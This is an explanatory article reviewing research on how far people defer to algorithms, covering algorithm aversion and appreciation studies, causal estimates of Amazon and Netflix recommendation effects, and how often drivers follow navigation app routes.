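Many everyday choices have no right answer. If a viewer takes Netflix's suggestion over the film they had in mind, a researcher can record the switch but can't call it over-reliance or apply the relative measures, because nobody can mark the choice wrong. Raees and Papangelis raise the same problem for AI that generates text, since its answers often aren't simply right or wrong.

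The measures also miss an algorithm's influence on which options people see. A viewer who rejects Netflix's first suggestion and picks its ninth would look independent. An override rate, such as the share of a program's suggestions that doctors reject, is also incomplete because it doesn't record what they would have done unaided. To measure how the options shown influence people, researchers have to change those options and see whether people choose differently.

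## Do people prefer advice from algorithms or from other people?

People prefer the algorithm in some experiments and the human in others. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion when people prefer a human's judgement even when an algorithm does at least as well, and algorithm appreciation when people give the same advice more weight if they think it comes from an algorithm. Each term became widely known through one paper, and the two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest.

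### Losing faith after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as a business school's admissions officer, reading the applications of real past students and predicting how each had ranked in the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. In the first of five studies, 361 people were split into four groups. Before the paid rounds, one group saw how well the model predicted the ranks of 15 students, another saw how well their own predictions did, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

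In the studies that used this task, people's own errors were 15–29% larger than the model's. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it and had less confidence in it, rating it about 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.1 among the others. Seeing their own larger errors had no clear effect on people's confidence in themselves.

Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dietvorst and colleagues reported a different statistic, but in their first study the difference between people who saw both forecasters perform and people who never saw the model perform converts to a d between 0.8 and 0.9.

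The effect was smaller (d of about 0.3) when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which the model made about half as much error as they did. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this study with 410 people and repeated it with 1,036, partly because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and d was about 0.5, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

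Many people still chose the model after seeing its mistakes. In the larger airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The drop may partly reflect disappointment. The control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six. But people also expected to get 17 right themselves and got about two, and seeing their own results didn't discourage them in the same way.

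### The same advice with a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the two-answer method in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They all saw the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it came from other participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other participants (d = 0.42).

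The pattern held when 215 people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

Both labels were truthful, because the "algorithm" was just an average of other people's guesses. But a label can also suggest quality. Someone who reads "algorithm" may imagine a calculation based on a lot of data and reasonably give the advice more weight, even if they have no liking for machines.

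In another experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained where the advice came from. The algorithm's estimate was the average of 314 people's guesses, while the human advice was the guess of one of those people, chosen at random. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice (0.34 on average) than to the person's (0.24). This was still far too little, because they would have been most accurate if they had adopted the algorithm's estimate almost completely.

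The two papers are compatible because Logg and colleagues never showed people the algorithm's mistakes. When they repeated the control condition of the airline study with 403 new participants, 88% bet on the algorithm over another participant, and 66% bet on it over themselves. Much apparent algorithm aversion may therefore be people trusting themselves too much. Expertise seems to strengthen that tendency. Seventy professionals in US national security gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

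Later attempts to reproduce the loss of faith after a mistake have had mixed results. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people decide how high to stack sandbags against a river over ten rounds. An adviser, described as either an algorithm or an expert, made a costly error in the first round and then gave good advice. After the error, people didn't turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and their use of the algorithm's advice rose more over the following rounds than their use of the expert's. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

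Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, report stronger evidence from two larger studies with analysis plans registered in advance. They gave people feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect. They expected people to prefer human advice after this, but people preferred the algorithm's.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 2015 paper. Leffrang's and Darrah's teams let people move part of the way towards the advice, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made them choose one forecaster for all the paid rounds. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes may therefore reduce people's willingness to hand decisions over to it more than their willingness to use its advice.

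### Combining hundreds of results

At least three large meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, appeared in 2025. One of them, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025), covered 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans (appreciation, d = 0.27) when they saw AI as more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. They preferred humans (aversion, d = −0.50) when either condition was missing.

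Jackson Lu, a co-author, said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large data sets. They resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances. By this reasoning, most people should be happy to let an app choose a route, because they expect it to know more about traffic than they do and don't need it to recognise their circumstances.

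Qin and colleagues also tested the simpler theory that people want machines for logical tasks and humans for emotional ones, but it didn't predict appreciation. Their own two conditions still leave a lot unexplained. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, even when both hold, the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies would still find aversion.

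Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found a small average preference for humans over AI (d = −0.21). If one person rated an AI and another rated a human doing the same job, the human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. Resistance to AI was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management, and weaker in more realistic studies and in more recent ones, where the average came close to zero.

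*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found a slightly smaller average of −0.15 across 287 effects and more than 119,000 people. Individual effects ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and a quarter were above 0.26, so a sizeable minority of experiments found that people preferred AI.

### Why the averages differ

An average across experiments depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. About a quarter of the effects in Qin and colleagues' analysis came from tasks that met both of their conditions for appreciation. Using their figures of 0.27 for those tasks and −0.50 for the rest, that mix would average about −0.31. If half the effects came from such tasks, the average would be about −0.12, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

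The choice of studies also matters in other ways. Qin and colleagues included some unpublished papers, while Li and colleagues included only papers from journals and conferences in the top half of their fields. The articles listed in Qin and colleagues' supplement all date from 2022 or earlier, so their figures mostly describe people who had never used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

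Many of those articles also have little to do with decisions people themselves hand over to algorithms. At least eight of the 83 are about job applicants, who don't make the decision, and five are about how readers judge news written by software. An average that includes such cases is probably a better measure of how people feel about AI in general than of whether they would let it pick a savings account.

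The results also depend on what researchers compare the algorithm with. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, 88% of participants chose the algorithm when the alternative was a stranger's judgment, but 66% did when the alternative was their own. Comparisons with experts are hard to interpret, because patients who prefer a doctor's advice to a computer's may simply believe that the doctor knows more, and it is hard to say how much weight a single expert's advice deserves.

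Researchers disagree about how people react to different kinds of AI. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots, while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The two teams drew on different collections of studies, which may explain the conflict, but neither result reliably supports a general claim about robots.

Results can also differ depending on whether studies measure attitudes or behaviour. Li and colleagues found average effects of −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, too close to tell apart. After they adjusted for other differences between the studies, acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes. Qin and colleagues also found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. In experiments, people seem slightly less favourable to AI in what they do than in what they say.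 This is weak evidence about daily life, though, because Li and colleagues counted an intention to use AI as behaviour, and only seven of their 287 effects came from real-world settings.

How much authority the AI has over the decision matters more clearly. Li and colleagues separated AI that only advises from AI that carries out decisions with little or no human involvement, and acceptance was 0.34 lower for AI that carries out decisions. More than half of their effects involved this second type. A single average therefore combines people's reactions to advice with their stronger reluctance to hand over the decision.

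### What reduces aversion

In three studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts.

This finding complicates measuring delegation. People who accept a forecast because they can change it keep some control, so letting them adjust it increases use of the algorithm without necessarily increasing delegation. But if people are allowed only tiny changes, or stop making them, the algorithm in practice determines the choice. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to record how many people choose to use the algorithm, and how often and how much they change its output.

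Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms. The average improvement was 0.23, on a scale very similar to Cohen's d. Changing the setting in which people meet the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two simple methods: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

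Comparisons between studies suggest other influences. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.48 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans and 0.36 higher when participants earned extra for good performance. It was 0.38 lower when the AI looked or talked like a human. Showing how the AI worked made no detectable difference, though only seven effects came from studies that did this. Because the experiments may also have differed in other ways, these figures are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one feature at a time.

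*In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many people moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't change their minds.

Reducing people's aversion to an algorithm improves their decisions only if its advice is better than their own judgment. In the forecasting experiments, the model was more accurate than the participants. But telling people that thousands of others found an app useful could just as easily make them rely more on a bad app.

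### When people are told to delegate

Some people don't delegate to AI even when they are told to use it. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates 16 small tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary buttons and forms. A second group could also type requests to an AI assistant that could do the tasks, and a third had the same assistant and was told to rely on it as much as possible.

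Some students in the third group used the assistant for many of the jobs, while others used it rarely or never. On average, the group used it only modestly more than students who had not received the instruction. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in how many messages people sent to the assistant, and this share stayed the same when the researchers took the instruction into account.

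The type of job made little difference to how often students used the assistant. Dizon and colleagues expected students to avoid it for risky operations, but the students sent it slightly more messages for deletions (0.39 per job) than for updates (0.25), and the differences between types of job weren't statistically significant. One possible explanation is that some people are generally more inclined to trust machines, but the researchers didn't measure trust, so they treat this as a hypothesis.

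Counting messages is a crude way to measure delegation, because a student who needs three attempts at one request scores higher than a student who hands over a whole job in one message. Students told to rely on the assistant averaged 5.7 clicks per job, compared with 10.0 for those without it, even though many sent few messages, so a few requests apparently replaced many clicks. The students also handed over little judgement, since the researchers had already decided what needed doing. The experiment covers one application and one group of young people, but here, as with weight of advice, an average hides very different behaviour.

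### Does stated aversion predict use?

Experiments find an aversion to AI on average, but this is a poor guide to how many people use it. About half of US adults told pollsters in 2026 that they use chatbots. Both findings can be true because most experiments test whether people prefer AI to a human, while everyday use often depends on whether a human is available, how much they charge and how long they take to reach. Someone may much prefer a doctor's opinion and still ask ChatGPT about a sore knee at midnight.

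One explanation for the shrinking aversion is that people resist AI less as they get used to it. The trends in Zehnle and colleagues' and Li and colleagues' analyses fit this explanation. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rose by 0.02 per year of publication, a rate at which a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years. In the sandbag experiment, people also used the algorithm's advice more as the rounds went on. But the advice was good after the first round, so they may have been learning that it was accurate rather than getting used to advice from an algorithm.

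The other explanation is that much of the aversion was an artefact of how researchers studied it. Participants often judge an AI in an imaginary situation, with nothing at stake and a human alternative described alongside. Zehnle and colleagues found that effects shrank as studies became more realistic, and Li and colleagues found higher acceptance when participants had a financial reason to do well. Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation when each person saw only the AI or only the human. However, Li and colleagues detected no difference between hypothetical and real-world settings. They had only seven real-world effects, so they could easily have missed one.

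If people are getting used to AI, falling aversion to algorithmic advice is a sign that they may hand over more decisions in future. If the early experiments exaggerated the aversion, people may have been willing to do so all along, and the trend partly reflects better research. We can't tell from existing trends which explanation is right, because newer studies may also use different methods and tasks. AI has also improved, so people may accept it more because it gives better advice.

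Repeating one experiment every few years with the same task and algorithm would rule out changes in method and in the quality of the advice. If aversion still fell, habituation would be a more convincing explanation. To test the artefact explanation, researchers could give some people an imaginary choice and others, in the same year, a real choice between the same options. Neither experiment would show whether stated preferences predict use. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people what they prefer and then record what those same people do.

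## How much do recommendations change what people buy and watch?

Amazon and Netflix can observe what customers do after seeing a recommendation without having to survey them. People have repeated for years that recommendations account for 35% of what people buy on Amazon and 75% or 80% of what they watch on Netflix. Both figures count choices made through a recommendation, including those people would have made without it. Researchers who tried to subtract such choices got much smaller numbers.

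### Where the company figures come from

In *How retailers can keep up with consumers*, an article for the consulting firm McKinsey, MacKenzie, Meyer and Noble (2013) wrote that 35% of what consumers buy on Amazon and 75% of what they watch on Netflix come from recommendations. They gave no source for either number.

The Amazon figure describes the company two decades ago and was already circulating almost seven years before that article. Greg Linden, who had worked on Amazon's early systems, repeated it in a one-sentence blog post, *35% of sales from recommendations* (2006), which quotes the writer Matt Marshall: "Amazon says 35 percent of product sales result from recommendations." The post doesn't define "result from." Amazon could have counted purchases made straight after a click on a suggested item, or every purchase of an item it had ever suggested to that customer, which would give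 a much higher figure.

Netflix's figure has measured different things over time. An earlier post, Linden's *The value of recommendations* (2006), quotes a New York Times report that Netflix had recommended roughly two-thirds of the films its subscribers rented. That count included recommended films that subscribers had already wanted to see for years.

The 80% figure comes from *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), in which Netflix employees Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" and that the other 20% came from search. Netflix therefore seems to have credited the recommender with everything viewers didn't search for. One of the recommender's rows is Continue Watching, so the 80% probably includes people returning to a series a friend told them about. The figure also counts hours, so one discovery can add weeks of viewing to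 it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt warned that counting hours gives "far too much credit" to long series.

Algorithms also influence some of the remaining 20%. When someone searches for a film that Netflix doesn't have, the software suggests others. Separating recommendations from searches is therefore a poor way to tell whether the viewer or the software made the choice.

University of Florida professor Anuj Kumar called the 35% and 75% figures "hard to believe" in the university's *How helpful are product recommendations, really?* (2018). One reason for doubt is that a recommendation can draw a shopper away from the item they were already looking at. A shop that credits the recommendation with the sale of the second item should also subtract the lost sale of the first.

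### Attributed share and causal share

The attributed share is the share of choices that passed through a recommendation, such as purchases made after clicking a suggested item. The causal share is the share of choices that would have been different without the algorithm.

Suppose an online shop records 1,000 page views, and 300 of them follow a click on a recommendation. The share attributed to recommendations is 30%. If shoppers would have found the products in 225 of those 300 views anyway by searching, recommendations caused only the other 75, and the causal share is 7.5%.

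A shop can read the attributed share from its records. The causal share depends on what shoppers would have done without the recommendation, which nobody can observe, so researchers must estimate it. The most reliable way is to hide recommendations from a random group of customers and compare them with the rest. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, describe one such experiment, which covered 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site for a month in 2012. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. They also describe an experiment on a mobile games platform, where personalised recommendations may have raised sales by up to 3.6% compared with an earlier period without any.

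These increases are far below 35%, but they don't measure the causal share either. If a recommendation leads someone to buy blue gloves instead of grey ones, the shop sells the same number of gloves, so the experiment shows no increase even though the algorithm changed the choice. Companies mostly want to know about extra sales, but measuring how much choice people hand over also requires counting these switches.

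The attributed share can also miss choices that recommendations influenced. A shopper may see a recommended book, close the page, then search for the title and buy it a week later, and the shop would attribute the sale to the search.

### Sudden surges on Amazon

Outsiders can't switch off Amazon's recommendations, so Sharma and colleagues looked for events that could partly substitute for an experiment. Their main difficulty was that people who want one product often want the ones shown beside it. Someone shopping for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat but might have searched for one anyway.

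The study used browsing records from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them through the Bing Toolbar, an add-on for Internet Explorer. The records covered 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014. A code in each web address showed whether the visitor had arrived by search, by a recommendation or in some other way. About 30% of the visits came from recommendations, and the share ranged from just under 30% for books to over half for shoes and clothing.

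The method has four steps:

1. **Find a surge.** On the day of the surge, a product had to get at least five times its usual daily visits, five times the previous day's and five times the previous week's average. Sharma and colleagues found 4,774 surges, affecting 4,126 products.
2. **Check that interest in the recommended products stayed steady.** When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, viewers may have become curious about all of Saunders' books. Such a case is useless, because people might have looked up the recommended titles anyway. The researchers kept a surge only if direct visits to the recommended products had varied, over the week before, by no more than 30% of the size of the jump.
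3. **Divide the extra recommendation clicks by the extra visits.** This gives the causal click rate, the share of visits in which the recommendation led someone to a page they would not otherwise have opened.
4. **Apply that rate to ordinary days** and compare the result with the clicks that actually happened.

An invented example shows how the last two steps work. A camping stove's web page normally gets 100 visits a day, and those visitors click 12 times on a recommended lamp. The day after a television presenter praises the stove, the page gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks on the lamp, while the number of people who go straight to the lamp doesn't change. The extra 1,000 visits brought 30 extra clicks, so the causal click rate is 3%. At that rate, the recommendation causes 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day. The other 9, or 75%, come from people who would have found the lamp by themselves.

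In the real data, the causal click rate was also about 3%, and recommendations caused about a quarter of the clicks on recommended products. Sharma and colleagues concluded that at least 75% of this traffic would probably have occurred without recommendations. Applying the one-quarter figure to all recommendation traffic on Amazon, they estimated that recommendations caused about 8% of page visits, close to the result of the Latin American experiment.

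They consider their estimate an upper limit on what recommendations caused. The method in effect removes the recommendations from one product page at a time. If Amazon removed all recommendations, shoppers would expect less help and search harder, so they would still find many of the same products.

But other features of the method could make the estimate too low. The second step favours recommended products that few people visit, and these may be less interesting. People who arrive in a surge may also behave differently from ordinary visitors. For example, if a discount attracted them, they might ignore full-price items nearby. Sharma and colleagues checked the price history of 30 products and found no noticeable change on the day of the surge. This makes discounts a less likely explanation, but the 30 products are a small part of the sample.

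In a second paper, *Split-Door Criterion* (2016), the same researchers analysed the same records without relying on surges. They looked for 15-day periods in which visits to a product and direct visits to a recommended one rose and fell independently. They found more than 7,000, with a mix of product types similar to that of Amazon's popular products. On average, 9.6% of visits led to a click on a recommendation, but only 2.6% led to a click through to a product the shopper would not otherwise have visited. Depending on the type of product, 50–80% of the traffic credited to recommendations would have happened anyway.

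This method works only if everything that makes people want a recommended product also affects direct visits to it, at least partly, which is plausible on a site with a search box. The two results agree well, but they come from the same people in the same nine months, so they are not independent. Both cover only the "Customers who bought this also bought" list, which wasn't tailored to the individual shopper, and both count page visits because the toolbar couldn't identify purchases. They are the best public evidence on how far Amazon's attributed share overstated its causal share in 2013–14, but weak evidence on the size of the gap today.

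### What would happen if Netflix's recommender were simpler

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) used Netflix's own data to analyse what about 2 million US users watched over 35 days in early 2025, when they had about 7,000 titles to choose from. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

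They built a choice model, a set of equations that predicts what each person will pick. Every day, each user watches one title or nothing. A title's appeal has two parts:

appeal = match with the user's taste + bonus for being recommended

The model learns a user's taste from the titles they have watched before. The bonus depends on the title and on its position, with separate values for the large banner at the top of the home page, the top 25 suggestions and the top 100. The model then turns appeal into a probability:

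chance of choosing a title = e^appeal / (1 + the sum of e^appeal for all titles)

The 1 stands for watching nothing. Suppose Netflix has only two films, A and B, and e^appeal is 1 for both. The user is then equally likely to watch A, B or nothing. If a recommendation raises A's value to 3, the chances become 60% for A, 20% for B and 20% for nothing. A gains about 27 percentage points, half from B and half from evenings when the user would have watched nothing.

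Netflix recommends what it expects people to like, so it is hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's taste. Zielnicki and colleagues used the fact that the recommender tries some suggestions at random to learn. Two users with the same history can therefore see different pages, and the researchers model those differences as random.

The researchers tested this assumption in a five-week experiment. Eight groups, each with about a million users, saw more titles of one kind, such as films or scripted shows, and fewer of other kinds. When less prominent titles lost viewers, the researchers recorded which titles gained them and how many people stopped watching. The model's predictions of these shifts had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

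Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to simulate three simpler recommenders. They measured engagement (the probability that a user watches anything on a given day) and how concentrated viewing was on a few titles.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a personalised method typical of about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |
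| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Someone who now watches Netflix on 50 days out of 100 would watch on 48 if Netflix used the older personalised method, 44 if it recommended the popular titles and 42 if it recommended the random ones.

All three simulations compare one algorithm with another. Even the random version fills the page with suggestions, and users can still search or resume a series from the Continue Watching row, so the 16% fall doesn't show what would happen if Netflix recommended nothing. In the model, removing the suggestions would lower engagement further because titles would lose the bonus they get from being suggested, but real users might respond by searching more.

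The experiment also supports these simulations less than the correlation suggests. It changed the mix of titles about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, whereas the simulations replace the whole recommender. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because users would trust a worse recommender less.

Engagement also leaves out switches from one title to another. In the example with two films, the chance of watching something rose from 67% to 80%, which is only half of the change in what the user chose. The concentration figures suggest that such switching matters, since with the popular titles most viewing would continue but much more of it would go to the same few shows. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt saw a related pattern in Netflix's tests, where some changes made one part of the service more popular without increasing total viewing, sometimes because they "simply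 cannibalize streaming from other parts of the product".

Zielnicki and colleagues come closer to measuring the share of viewing that recommendations cause. Netflix users who see a title recommended are much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. The researchers attribute 51.3% of this gap to Netflix picking people who were already more likely to watch, 6.8% to the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% to the extra effect it has on the people Netflix picks. So at least 51% of the viewing of a title by people who see it recommended would have happened without the recommendation. This figure depends on the model and on removing one title while the other recommendations stay in place.

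### Reminding people or informing them

A recommendation might work by reminding people that a film exists, or by indicating that they would probably like it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them.

The researchers followed more than 1,000 users for six months. They took the 750 films that the site would have recommended most strongly to each user and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend only films from the first group. Surveys asked the user how good they expected some films in the second group to be, which brought those films to mind without recommending them. The third group was a control, with neither recommendations nor survey questions.

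Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Asking users about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised it by 1.8 points, to 3.0%, so the reminder that comes with being asked explains little of the recommendation's effect. Recommendations also moved users' expectations of a film towards the site's predicted rating, especially when they had been unsure about it, and made them more likely to open its details page.

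These figures suggest that people would have watched 40% of the recommended films they saw anyway (1.2 out of 3.0). This is lower than the 51% or more on Netflix and about 75% on Amazon, but the three numbers don't form a trend. People visit MovieLens because they want suggestions, whereas many Amazon shoppers arrive with a product in mind. The MovieLens figure may also exaggerate the effect of recommendations, because watching a recommended film leaves less time for a control film. MovieLens doesn't show films, so it presumably relies on users to report what they watched.

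Even an accurate causal share wouldn't measure how much people delegate to algorithms. Someone who reads about a recommended film and then decides to watch it adds as much to the share as someone who lets the next title play automatically, if neither would have watched what they watched otherwise.

### Assistants that choose and pay

A shopping agent can choose and buy a product without showing the shopper a list of recommendations. So far, people seem to use AI much more for the earlier stages of shopping. McKinsey's *Rewiring retail in Europe* (2026) reports that 61% of European consumers use AI to discover and evaluate products, while fully autonomous purchasing "remains limited and uncertain". The 61% includes anyone who consults AI at all, so it doesn't show how often people buy what AI suggests.

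Counting the purchases that agents complete would come closer to measuring delegation, but it would have the same weakness as Amazon's 35%. Every one of those purchases would be attributed to the agent, whether the shopper named the exact product or asked for "good headphones under £100" and accepted whatever arrived.

To estimate the share of choices that an agent changes, researchers could give shoppers and the agent the same instruction and set of products, then count how often their choices differ. They would also need to have the shoppers choose again a few weeks later, because people don't always repeat their own choices. If the agent's choices differed from the shoppers' in 40% of cases, and the shoppers' second choices differed from their first in 25%, the share that the agent changed would be closer to 15% than to 40%.

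Researchers could use a mock shop to test what influences a shopping agent. They could send the agent the same request hundreds of times while shuffling the order of the products, their prices, their ratings and any "sponsored" labels. If the agent often picks whatever is in the top row, the page layout partly determines a choice the shopper meant to leave to the agent. The results would apply only to the version tested, since a new model might shop differently.

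### Tastes that change and options nobody sees

These methods measure effects over days or months. The Amazon studies used windows of one to two weeks, the MovieLens experiment lasted six months, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that Netflix's tests typically ran for two to six months. An algorithm that changes people's tastes over several years could have a much larger effect than these methods would detect.

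The Netflix model may even count such an effect as the user's own preference. Suppose Netflix suggested a Korean drama to someone in 2022, and they have watched Korean dramas ever since. The model learns their taste from what they watched, so it treats that taste as something they would have had without recommendations. If they now search for a new Korean drama by name, the attributed share misses the influence too. Withholding personalised recommendations from a group of users for years would reveal more. Short tests can also overstate the influence of recommendations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt noticed that existing members sometimes watch more after a change just because it brings up titles they hadn't come across before.

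The options people never see are even harder to study. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, a typical Netflix member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds and 10 to 20 titles. The catalogue has 7,000 titles, so the recommender has removed more than 99% of them before the member considers any. Zielnicki and colleagues can simulate a different selection from the same catalogue, but the Amazon methods measure only visits to products the site recommended. These methods can't detect a product that a shopper would have found and preferred if the recommendations hadn't taken up their attention.

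People who use a shopping agent may see only the product that arrives. They can't report in a survey which products the agent rejected, and the receipt doesn't list them. Researchers could study the rejected products only if the company running the agent kept a record of every product the agent considered.

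## How often do drivers and walkers follow the route an app suggests?

Companies that run navigation apps record both the route they suggest and the route the driver takes, so they can compare the two. In two such comparisons, from Seoul and Beijing, drivers followed the suggested route on about 70% of trips. Many of those drivers would have taken the same road without the app, so the figure, like Amazon's 35%, doesn't measure how often the recommendation changed what people did.

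### What the app decides

The traveller chooses the destination and usually the departure time, and the app picks the roads. *Towards Full Candidate Interaction* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amap, a Chinese navigation service owned by Alibaba, generates more than a hundred possible routes for each request, drops the clearly worse ones, ranks the rest and presents the best. The driver can still pick an alternative or ignore the app, but the app has removed most of the options before the driver looks, much as Netflix does on its home page. Some apps also switch the driver to another road if traffic changes on the way.

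Many people use only some of a navigation app's functions. In the surveys behind *How is GPS used?*, people reported using GPS more often for time and traffic estimates than for turn-by-turn directions or route planning. A driver who uses only the estimates still chooses which roads to take.

### How many trips involve an app

Most people use navigation sometimes, but few use it on every trip. The motoring organisation RAC surveyed 1,601 UK drivers and found that 91% used a sat-nav: 8% on every journey, 30% on most and 53% occasionally, according to TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*. The car marketplace AutoScout24 (2026) surveyed 500 people in Austria and found that a third used navigation on most trips, including 49% of those under 30.

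In Germany, 84% of people aged 16 and over use navigation apps in everyday life, according to *Nur 3 von 10 würden sich noch gut mit gedruckten Karten zurechtfinden* ("Only 3 in 10 would still manage well with printed maps"), a 2026 report on a telephone survey of 1,006 people by Bitkom, a digital industry association. 28% used such an app at least once a week, and 1% did so daily, but half said they would be lost in everyday life without one. People may use the app mainly for the trips they would find hardest, in which case frequency of use understates how much they depend on it.

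People use navigation apps much more on unfamiliar trips than on familiar ones. In a survey of 237 people in Atlanta, 78% used an app for directions on first-time trips, 74% on infrequent trips and 46% on regular commutes, according to the University of Florida's *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?* (2021). *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that, among older UK drivers who used GPS, 72% used it mainly for the whole journey to a new destination and 12% used it mainly for the whole journey to a familiar one.

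These figures are based on counting people. A ten-day diary in *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* comes closer to counting trips, and participants used GPS on 24.5% of their trips from home. The study also gives 35.3% for familiar places and 64.5% for unfamiliar ones, which add up to almost 100%, so they probably show how the GPS trips divided, not how often people used GPS on each kind of trip. If so, the rate on familiar trips must be well below 24.5%, since most people make far more familiar trips than unfamiliar ones. Participants' scores on an earlier questionnaire about GPS use had no significant correlation with their diary entries, which casts some doubt on questionnaires.

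There is less evidence about walkers. *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* reports a survey of about 300 US adults, of whom between 16% and 25% never used a navigation app on foot. The range is wide because the reasons for excluding people from the analysis overlapped. It is also harder to observe whether walkers follow a suggested route. A walker may study the route at home and then walk it from memory, in which case the app's records would show a search but no trip.

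### The route suggested and the route driven

*The Analysis of drivers' compliance rate in car navigation systems* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2010) used logs from T-map, a Korean navigation service, to compare suggested and actual routes for about 26,000 requests in the Seoul area. The requests came from one weekday and one Sunday in December 2009. Drivers followed the suggested route on 68% of trips in the weekday rush hour, 73% at other times on the weekday and 69% on the Sunday. The paper doesn't specify how large a detour counted as not following the route.

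Drivers complied more on trips under 10 km (75–79%) than on longer ones (65–70%). Earlier studies had reported the opposite and attributed this to drivers knowing the roads better on short trips. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer trips had lower compliance because commuters from satellite towns have their own preferences about where to join a main road or cross the Han River. A simpler explanation is that long trips have more junctions, so a driver who is equally likely to leave the route at each one is less likely to follow a long route all the way.

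The Beijing figure comes from *R4* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 29.7 million Amap trips by 5.2 million users and found that drivers left their chosen route on 33% of them. The study excluded trips on which the driver changed destination or went to refuel. It counted any other departure from the chosen route, even onto an alternative the app had displayed. But it treated drivers as compliant if they rejected the app's top suggestion, picked another of its routes and stayed on it.

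Guo and colleagues, who also work on Amap, report a much higher figure of 85.7%, but it measures how much the recommended and driven routes overlap. Someone who follows the app for nine kilometres out of ten and then takes a short cut has an overlap of about 90%, yet Cheng and colleagues would count the trip as a deviation. The rise from 67% to 85.7% is therefore no evidence that Chinese drivers now follow the app more closely. Guo and colleagues also got their figure by running a new model on records of past trips, so it partly measures how well the model predicts drivers' choices.

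Drivers say they mostly follow the route an app suggests. In the Atlanta survey, 25% of app users said they followed it on every trip, and another 46% on 80–99% of trips. These respondents may not have counted small detours that a log would record. In the RAC survey, only 12% said they followed instructions without question.

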